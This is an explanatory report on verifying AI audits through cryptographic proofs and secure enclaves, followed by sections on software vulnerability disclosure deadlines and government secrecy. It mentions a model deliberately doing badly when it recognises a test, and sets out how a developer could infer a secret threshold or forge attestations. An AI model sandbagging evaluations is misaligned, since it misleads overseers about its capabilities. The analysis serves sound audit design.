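Running an AI model also consists of additions and multiplications, so a developer can in principle commit to a model's weights and prove that this exact model gave a certain answer. This is difficult because of the number of operations involved. A language model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 14 billion for every token, the fragment of a word that models read and write, while comparing 31 with 40 took only a handful.

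ZkAudit, a protocol from 2024, showed that the idea worked on a small scale, for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. A developer committed to its training data and weights, proved that the weights came from training on that data, and could then answer an auditor's questions with further proofs. Proofs about language models were slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

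By November 2026, *Sable* (2026) had cut the time to 92 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, using one graphics processor and an input of about 4,000 tokens. This excludes about 24 minutes of one-time preparation per machine and the work of committing to the weights, which a developer does once per model. More importantly, the zero-knowledge mode does not exist yet, so the proof shows that the calculation is correct but does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. *NanoZK* (2026) aims to hide the model and proves the calculation layer by layer, but its estimate of about two minutes on 12 graphics processors is a projection for a model the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. *NanoZK* had proved complete blocks of the network only at a smaller size.

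Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates proving times by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data, and it does not prove a complete training run. A regulator could not yet rely on this method to check a secret criterion that depended on how a large model was trained.

At *Sable*'s speed, proving an exam of 100 questions with inputs of 4,000 tokens would take about two and a half hours on one processor. That is fast enough for a test that a government runs a few times a year. The last step, comparing the number of correct answers with a secret cut-off, adds almost no time.

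A test of an AI agent is far longer. If the agency gives the model ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses a million tokens, the test uses a billion tokens. At the same speed, the proof would take about 260 days on one processor, or just under three days on a hundred. A real proof would need more computation than this, because each token takes more work to process in a long session than in a short one, and because the leading models are much larger than Qwen2.5-32B. Even so, a rich government could probably pay for it if proving continues to get faster.

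The model's calculations are only part of such a test, because an agent also runs programs, breaks into practice computers and reads the results. To prove the whole test, the agency would also have to prove every instruction those machines executed. If the agent contacts a real website, no proof can establish what the website should have returned. The agency can only commit to a log of what the website did return and ask outsiders to accept that log.

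A proof can't cover an expert's judgement, because no program computes it. If three biologists decide that a model's answers would give "meaningful help" to someone making a weapon, the agency could prove that three people from an approved list signed the verdict, without naming them, and that the rule required three signatures. This would stop an official from inventing a panel, but it wouldn't show whether the biologists had been careful.

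*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a kind of proof that takes less computation but gives less certainty. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then opens those along a path through the network for the verifier to check. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, though the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes. The proof also contains the model weights along the path, so a developer who wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit how many paths it opens. A one-off test can't show whether the model on sale is still the one the agency tested, but spot checks of this kind might help. A developer could commit to the weights at the time of the test, and customers could ask for occasional proofs that their answers came from those weights.

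When both the test and the model are secret, neither side has everything it needs to make the proof. The agency has the tasks and the developer has the weights, so for either to make the proof alone, the other would have to hand over its secret. Cryptographic methods let two parties calculate jointly on secrets that neither reveals, but they add yet more work to every step. If both sides trust the hardware, it is usually less work to put the tasks and the weights together inside a secure enclave.

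## Auditing inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read the tasks or the model inside it. Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, has tried the method with Anthropic, Google and two government institutes.

### Why evaluators need secrecy too

A developer has reasons to hide its model's weights, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators also need protection and seldom get it. They list what each side wants to keep private and what it requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side requires something that the other wants to hide.

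Evaluators usually test a company's model through an online connection that the company runs, so the company can record every question. The questions may then end up in the training data of its next model, by accident or on purpose. Some companies promise certain customers to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

Evaluators may need to hide their methods too. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could do this only because it knew the test so precisely. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

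The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but that reveals the test.

One objection to secret tests is that the public cannot judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and propose that an accreditation body approve evaluators. Another objection is that developers know their own models best and could help evaluators test them. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have made the audit more successful if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would remain more independent.

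### How an enclave runs a secret test

The agency in the earlier example has 50 hacking tasks and a secret rule that a model is dangerous if it solves at least 20. The procedure below follows *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

1. **Isolation.** One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a fresh key, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
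2. **Measurement.** The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test.
3. **Attestation.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key that it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
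4. **Checking.** The agency and the developer each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. Each also supplies a nonce, which the chip includes in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. **Loading.** The report contains a public key that the enclave made when it started. The agency uses it to send the tasks and the rule over an encrypted channel, and the developer sends the model in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
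6. **Release.** Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs it, sends out "dangerous" or "not dangerous", deletes everything and shuts down.

The fourth step works only if the two sides know what software each hash stands for. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. One honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

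If the program contains the whole marking procedure, the attestation is good evidence that the holder applied the rule as written. The program can also check the loaded rule against a commitment that the agency published in January, and halt before marking if they don't match.

The two sides may want to hide parts of the program as well as the data. A developer's code for running its model can reveal the model's design, and an agency's marking code can reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list might allow adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. The agency would then know that the hidden code could not send the agency's tasks anywhere, but not whether it ran the model at full strength, because a program can spoil a model's answers using only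 arithmetic.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into three protocols and built a prototype. Their design also covers customers' use of the model after the test.

In the first protocol, which is optional, the developer sends the full model to an enclave, which compresses it by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave then publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. This lets an auditor test a version that fits into a small enclave.

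During the audit, the developer loads the model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area that prevents either side's code from interfering with the measurements. It publishes one overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. The result and statement go into a public log.

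In the last protocol, which serves customers, another enclave takes the audit records from the log, hashes the model that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the records. Each customer receives an answer and a signed record linking that answer to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A customer who receives a harmful answer can show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

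The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's secure enclaves, which have no graphics processor. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor running the model at higher precision.

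| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core machine, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from running without a graphics processor. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The overhead they report, 21.7 times, is for the ordinary four-core machine. They expect a version using graphics processors with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

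The prototype would be adequate for a short written exam. With this small model, an agent test that used a billion tokens would cost about $58,000, which a government could afford, but it would take one machine 17 years.

Compression could also change an audit's verdict. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the version on the graphics processor. If a secret rule classified any model scoring above 55% as dangerous, the compressed version would pass the audit even though the full version, which the developer sold, exceeded the limit. The signed link between the two hashes shows that one model came from the other, but not that they are equally capable.

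### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets one organisation submit code for another to approve. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early pilot in 2023, in which the French video site Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to practise on. Dailymotion read the researchers' code before allowing it to run, so the pilot did not hide their questions from the company. Without seeing the underlying data, the researchers found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. In a similar project, EleutherAI let outsiders use PySyft to examine a language model's unpublished training data.

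A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute used an enclave to protect both the model and the test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

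Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot missed the central milestone because neither organisation had put a real secret at risk.

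In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of one of Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini models on confidential prompts in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In one test, the nonprofit AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

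| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (proprietary) |
| Test | Five rows of public biology data | Unreleased prompts on harmful content |
| Set-up kept from the developer | The data, but not the test code | The prompts and the model's responses |
| Set-up kept from the evaluator | The weights, but not the model's design | The weights |

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and marked them outside the enclave, so the attestation could not show that they had followed their marking rules. An agency that wanted to prove it had applied a secret threshold would have to do the marking inside the enclave, which is easy for a multiple-choice exam but hard for anything that needs an expert's judgement.

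Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose several gaps in the Gemini pilots. Google's engineers could not rewrite all their code to use only open-source operations, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, and AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of Google's enclave software, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Together, these gaps matter because enclaves are supposed to protect the user's data unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire. In these pilots, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested, and some of its code ran alongside the prompts without the evaluators seeing it. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than an enclave is meant to require.

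It is also unclear how well the method would work on the largest models. *Double Blind Evals* describes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as "frontier class", but the model ran on a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these processors just to hold its weights. All of them would need enclave protection and encrypted links, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of this kind as their next milestone. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about the model.

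*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said that such tests needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. They put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but they cite a 2023 Nvidia article for that number and report no measurement of their own. Their view seems right for a model that fits on one processor, but nobody in either pilot had to solve the engineering problem for larger models. NIST has begun a research collaboration with OpenMined that may produce further evidence.

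### Trusting the chip maker

In a secure enclave, a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The customer no longer has to trust the cloud company but must trust the manufacturer. If the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, anyone who obtains them can create a fake enclave with a valid certificate. The lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them.

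Trask and colleagues reply that every customer gets the same closed layers, so a cloud operator can't use them to target one victim. That is reassuring about targeting by the operator, but less so about a flaw or back door that affects every customer. In the Nitro system, Amazon also fills two of the roles, securing the hardware and running the cloud.

Researchers broke several enclaves in autumn 2025. *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security* reports that the Battering RAM attack let an intruder read and alter data protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Another attack, WireTap, let an intruder read SGX data without leaving any sign. Both worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

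TEE.fail, published in late October, worked on newer servers. The researchers wrote on a website quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that they had in some cases extracted secret attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status". They could also use stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection and run a workload with no enclave while it appeared to have one. The attack affects AMD's SEV-SNP, the type of enclave OpenMined's partners used in 2024, and Intel's TDX, the type used in 2026.

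A dishonest developer with a stolen attestation key could defeat a secret test by running ordinary software that looked like an enclave to the agency. The agency would find the signature valid and upload its tasks, which the developer could then read. The developer could also sign a false result. Requiring the latest software would not help, since the researchers extracted keys from up-to-date machines.

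Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its view that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. All three attacks require physical access to the server, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Wombatech (2025) complains of "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" about what enclaves can withstand.

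The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet. It offers little reassurance in an audit if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then has both physical access and a motive to cheat. If the machine were moved to the agency's building, the agency could steal the weights. A guarded site run by someone with no stake in either side's secret would be better.

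The manufacturers' excuse did not cover a later flaw, Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the attack worked through firmware that AMD's own security model treats as untrusted.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. A false result would stand out unless someone had broken every system. But each enclave would hold a copy of the tasks and the model, so an intruder could steal them by breaking just one. An agency might accept that risk if it cares most about getting a trustworthy result, but probably should not if its tasks describe working attacks.

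### The model tested and the model on sale

A developer could also pass the audit with one model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that commercial success and a good audit result can conflict, which gives the developer a motive. They suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Identifiers help honest developers keep track of versions, but they don't stop a dishonest developer from attaching one to the wrong model.

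The customer protocol in *Attestable Audits* is stronger because the enclave computes the hash from the weights it is running. The developer has to serve its customers from enclaves for this to work. It also has to repeat the audit whenever it updates the weights, since even a tiny change gives a new hash.

The hashes should differ if the agency tests a version without safeguards, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full capabilities. In that case, the developer could add the safeguards through further training inside an enclave, which would sign a statement that the model on sale came from the one the agency tested. Schnabl and colleagues say their preparation step could include such training.

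A model with the same weights can behave differently in an audit and in deployment. It may deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, or the developer may give customers better tools than it gave the agency. The hash would have to cover those tools as well as the weights, and it still would not show whether the model had deliberately done badly.

### Finding the threshold from the verdicts

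Even if an enclave keeps the threshold secret during each test, a developer can work it out over several tests, because each verdict lets them halve the range of possible values. Suppose a model is judged dangerous if it solves at least *k* of 50 tasks, and the developer has a model that can solve all 50. The developer adds hidden code that blanks out every answer after the first 25, so the model scores exactly 25. If the verdict is "dangerous", *k* is 25 or less. Otherwise, it is 26 or more.

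With a true threshold of 20, the search could go like this:

| Query | Score submitted | Verdict | Values of *k* still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Dangerous | 0–25 |
| 2 | 12 | Not dangerous | 13–25 |
| 3 | 18 | Not dangerous | 19–25 |
| 4 | 21 | Dangerous | 19–21 |
| 5 | 19 | Not dangerous | 20–21 |
| 6 | 20 | Dangerous | 20 |

Each yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the possibilities. Five verdicts can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 values, but six can distinguish 2⁶ = 64, so six are always enough to identify which of the 51 possible thresholds is in use. The developer can thus learn the threshold without seeing any tasks or breaking any encryption. It can then weaken its model until the model solves 19 tasks, and sell it as "not dangerous".

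An agency could slow the search by refusing hidden code or drawing different tasks each time, since either would make it harder for the developer to control its score exactly. It could also limit each developer to two verdicts, which would leave up to 13 possible values. But three developers could then pool their results and find the number.

Someone also has to count the verdicts each developer receives. In *Attestable Audits*, each enclave starts with blank memory, which stops one user's data from leaking to the next but also leaves the enclave with no record of earlier queries. The agency would have to keep the count itself and withhold its approval when a developer reached the limit, or have the program check a public log before running.

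PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the result, so the agency could keep the verdicts on experimental versions to itself. That would be hard to reconcile with the US executive order, under which developers can learn whether a model still under development counts as covered. There is no public information on how many times they may ask.

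## Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help a holder keep its criterion secret permanently, whereas security researchers who find flaws in other people's software usually keep them secret only for a while. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a patch. Many researchers set a deadline and publish when it passes, whether or not the vendor is ready. An AI agency could set a similar deadline for revealing a secret threshold, but it would have no patch to wait for and would probably be setting the deadline for itself.

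### Ninety days, then thirty

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-documented deadlines. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the private report to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the technical details. If the vendor misses it, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A vendor can ask for a grace period of up to 14 days if it commits to releasing the patch in that time. These details come from the policy and from Willis (2021), a post on its introduction.

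| Vendor releases a patch | Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, in a grace period | Day 120 |
| Not by day 90, with no grace period | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

A vendor can't keep a flaw secret by denying that it matters. If the vendor declines to issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's response. But a vendor could maximize secrecy by finishing its patch early and holding it until day 90, which would keep the details secret for 120 days in all. Its users would be exposed for longer, and Project Zero would have trouble telling whether the vendor had held the patch back or had needed the time to finish it.

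In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of publishing a notice about each flaw roughly a week after reporting it to the vendor. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. The first list, in *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), included two flaws in Microsoft Windows, reported on 17 July with a deadline of 15 October. The notices are meant for companies that build on other companies' software (Willis, 2025). A chip maker may fix its driver months before phone makers pass the fix on to customers, and a phone maker that sees the notice knows to ask for it. Attackers can read the notices too, but Willis argues that they contain nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. That seems right for a program as large as Windows, which everyone already assumes has undiscovered flaws.

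The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, has used a shorter deadline since October 2000. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch. This deadline is more flexible, though. CERT/CC negotiates dates with vendors and may publish earlier or later if attackers are using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard.

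Project Zero allows more time but fewer exceptions. Its FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019) lists every case in which Google extended a deadline, and by how many days. Google did so in ten of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the team follows its own rule because the exceptions are few and public.

### Whether deadlines speed up patches

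For more than a decade before Project Zero was founded, its future researchers let vendors choose when to disclose flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. According to the team's figures to 29 July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within Project Zero's deadline, and the team disclosed the other 95 without a patch.

Of the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when grace periods began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during a grace period, which left 60 unpatched. When vendors missed the 90-day deadline, they had a patch ready within the next two weeks about four times out of five. Vendors appear to plan their work around the deadline, though Project Zero grants extra time only when a patch is already on its way.

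These figures have no comparison group. Google Project Zero does report that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years of reports on the same product, and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates, but other things may have changed at those companies over that period.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to test whether vendors patched flaws sooner when the public knew about them. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which may mean that a trusted go-between also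 speeds up patching.

The data cover 2001 to 2003 and can be interpreted in different ways. The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long the flaws survived and contrasted the raw curve with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The curve doesn't refute the estimate, because it mixes severe flaws with trivial ones and fast vendors with slow ones, but the effect isn't obvious from the plot. The study is also only indirect evidence about deadlines, which are supposed to get flaws patched before anyone publishes them.

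Publishing a flaw before it is patched can also help attackers. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, they found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem faster. Project Zero responds that its reports usually describe one link in a chain of flaws, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do, and that it publishes very few flaws unpatched. There is fairly good evidence that deadlines make vendors patch faster, but the evidence that it is safe to publish after a missed deadline depends on vendors rarely missing one.

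### More flaws than maintainers can fix

AI has made that condition harder to meet. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also describes a real shortage of people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company had another 827 confirmed serious flaws still to report.

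If maintainers missed the deadline as rarely as Project Zero's vendors, a strict rule would require Anthropic to publish, unpatched, about 227 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November. That is more than twice as many as Project Zero had published unpatched in its history. Volunteer maintainers with a backlog would probably miss the deadline far more often.

Maintainers need more time to fix flaws before disclosure, but attackers with similar models could find the same flaws, which is a reason for shorter deadlines. Anthropic's 90-day disclosure window will shrink in 2027. If maintainers can't keep up, Anthropic will have to publish dangerous details or grant so many extensions that the deadline becomes ineffective.

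### When the government keeps the flaw

The US government also finds flaws, and it sometimes keeps them secret so that its agencies can use them for hacking. It decides which ones to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the process under its original 2010 charter. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board. They have five days to say how disclosure would affect their offensive or defensive operations. If they can't agree, the board votes. If the vote is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the vendor. Otherwise, the board reconsiders each year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using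 the flaw.

In 2017, a revised charter put the National Security Council in charge and required the government to disclose a flaw by default, unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. One factor is the risk to the public and to critical infrastructure, but the board has not revealed how it measures that risk. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to measure it, because they can't trace every product that contains their code.

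The early history shows that a secret procedure can fail badly without outsiders noticing. From 2010 to 2013 the agencies did not follow the charter. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally. The public learned of the process in 2014, when the government denied a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. Officials cited the process as evidence that they would have disclosed such a flaw.

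Flaws are also exempt from the board's review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or receives them from a foreign government under certain agreements. So even if the charter strongly favors disclosure, agencies could hold many flaws to which it never applied.

By law, the Director of National Intelligence must give Congress's intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, excluded from it and disclosed. The director must also publish an unclassified appendix. The requirement goes back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the appendix for the 2023 fiscal year had appeared, and Senator Ron Wyden had published it. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government reports that it disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and ten that had come up in earlier years.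 The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that vendors patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

Officials had previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that held in 2023, the board kept no more than four that year, but outsiders can't check because the appendix omits the total. The most useful figure is the ten older flaws, which shows that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision, although the public can't tell whether the board kept those flaws for one year or eight. The process sets no limit on how long the board can keep a flaw secret. The 2017 charter is also only policy, so a president can change the default as long as the committees hear about it.

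### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A dispute in December 2026 involved the kind of secret Project Zero keeps, but with the government controlling its release. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies named no systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

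Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The joint statement contains no date for releasing the new findings, and the government does not appear to have set one. The closest equivalent to a patch is a move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up that move, starting with their most critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs by mid-2027, which could serve as a release date if everyone else were ready by then. But banks and hospitals may take much longer, and the details may never be harmless, because a spy who had stored old encrypted messages might still be able to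 read them after the switch.

The NSA has considerable influence over what happens until then. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter stayed secret for months and that the administration asked the companies to pause their research, partly for fear that China would steal it. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause. The agency is considering whether to require that people doing such research hold security clearances and show it any significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

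There is a good case for withholding a working attack on encryption that most of the internet still uses. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit from delay. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. If the NSA had made a timestamped commitment, it could help answer that question later. The companies could have used the same method to establish the dates of their own discoveries, but their joint statement contains no hash.

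Soghoian also describes how people tried to work out the missing details. The programmer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred that someone may have found a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve encryption without a quantum computer. Nobody has officially confirmed this. The internet relies on only a handful of such algorithms, so even a vague warning narrows the search for the flaw much more than a notice about Windows does. Soghoian argues that official silence also encourages panic and a rushed, expensive migration.

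VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, some developers have already received verdicts that outsiders never heard about, under rules that may or may not include the covered-model threshold.

### What could replace the patch

Project Zero can enforce its deadline because it has the details of the flaw and can publish them even if the vendor objects. With a secret threshold, the agency has the only copy, and anyone who leaks it may go to prison. The deadline would also serve a different purpose. A vendor can remove the danger of publication by fixing its software, while an agency can only make sure that its rule, and the way it applied the rule, will look reasonable later. That pressure is useful, but it gives the agency little reason to want the date to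 arrive.

The analogy applies directly to some of the secret material. If a hacking task copies a real flaw, the agency could release the task once the vendor has patched the flaw and users have had time to update.

The cut-off needs a different trigger for disclosure, most naturally its replacement. If the agency used a cut-off of 40 out of 100 tasks in 2026 and switched to new tasks and a new cut-off in 2027, it could then publish the old number, the old testing procedure and any tasks it no longer uses. Developers would learn something about how the agency thinks, but they couldn't train directly for the new test. The agency could avoid publication by changing a few tasks each year and never declaring the old test retired, so the rule would also need a maximum age.

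Another possible trigger is the spread of the ability that the test measures. Once anyone can download a model that scores above 40, the agency can no longer keep that ability scarce by restricting new models, and attackers would learn less from its tasks than from the model. The agency could check for this by testing open-weight models as they appear. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had reported the result honestly, so a score on a similar public test might be a better trigger, even if the two tests don't match exactly.

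Following the example of Project Zero's notices, an agency could announce soon after a model goes on sale that it had tested the model, when it did so, and which edition of its rule it used. It should be more careful about publishing verdicts. If it published a list of covered models, outsiders could compare their scores on public tests and estimate the threshold, much as Valsorda worked backwards from the NSA's guidance.

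A fixed date would cover cases in which no such event occurs. Classified US records have declassification dates, which officials can extend. Project Zero's extensions are a useful model because the team allows a set number of days for a stated reason and lists the exceptions publicly.

The agency could still miss its own date, even if Congress wrote that date into law. Congress set a legal deadline for the yearly appendix on software flaws, and most of those appendices never appeared. A court or an inspector that held a sealed copy and had legal authority to publish it when the date passed would be in a position closer to Project Zero's.

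## Secret surveillance law and scheduled declassification

Congress has already set a deadline for one kind of secret rule, the opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court meets in secret to approve national security surveillance, and its opinions determine what US surveillance law allows. Since 2015 the government has had to review the important ones for publication. Most other classified material, presumably including the threshold for covered frontier models, follows a general declassification timetable that can take decades.

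### A secret reading of a public law

Congress created the court in 1978 to oversee and authorise surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026). Usually only the government appears before it and nobody argues the other side.

In May 2006 the court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA records of all their customers' calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The orders relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every record was relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered, and the court agreed. The court's interpretation of this public law was classified.

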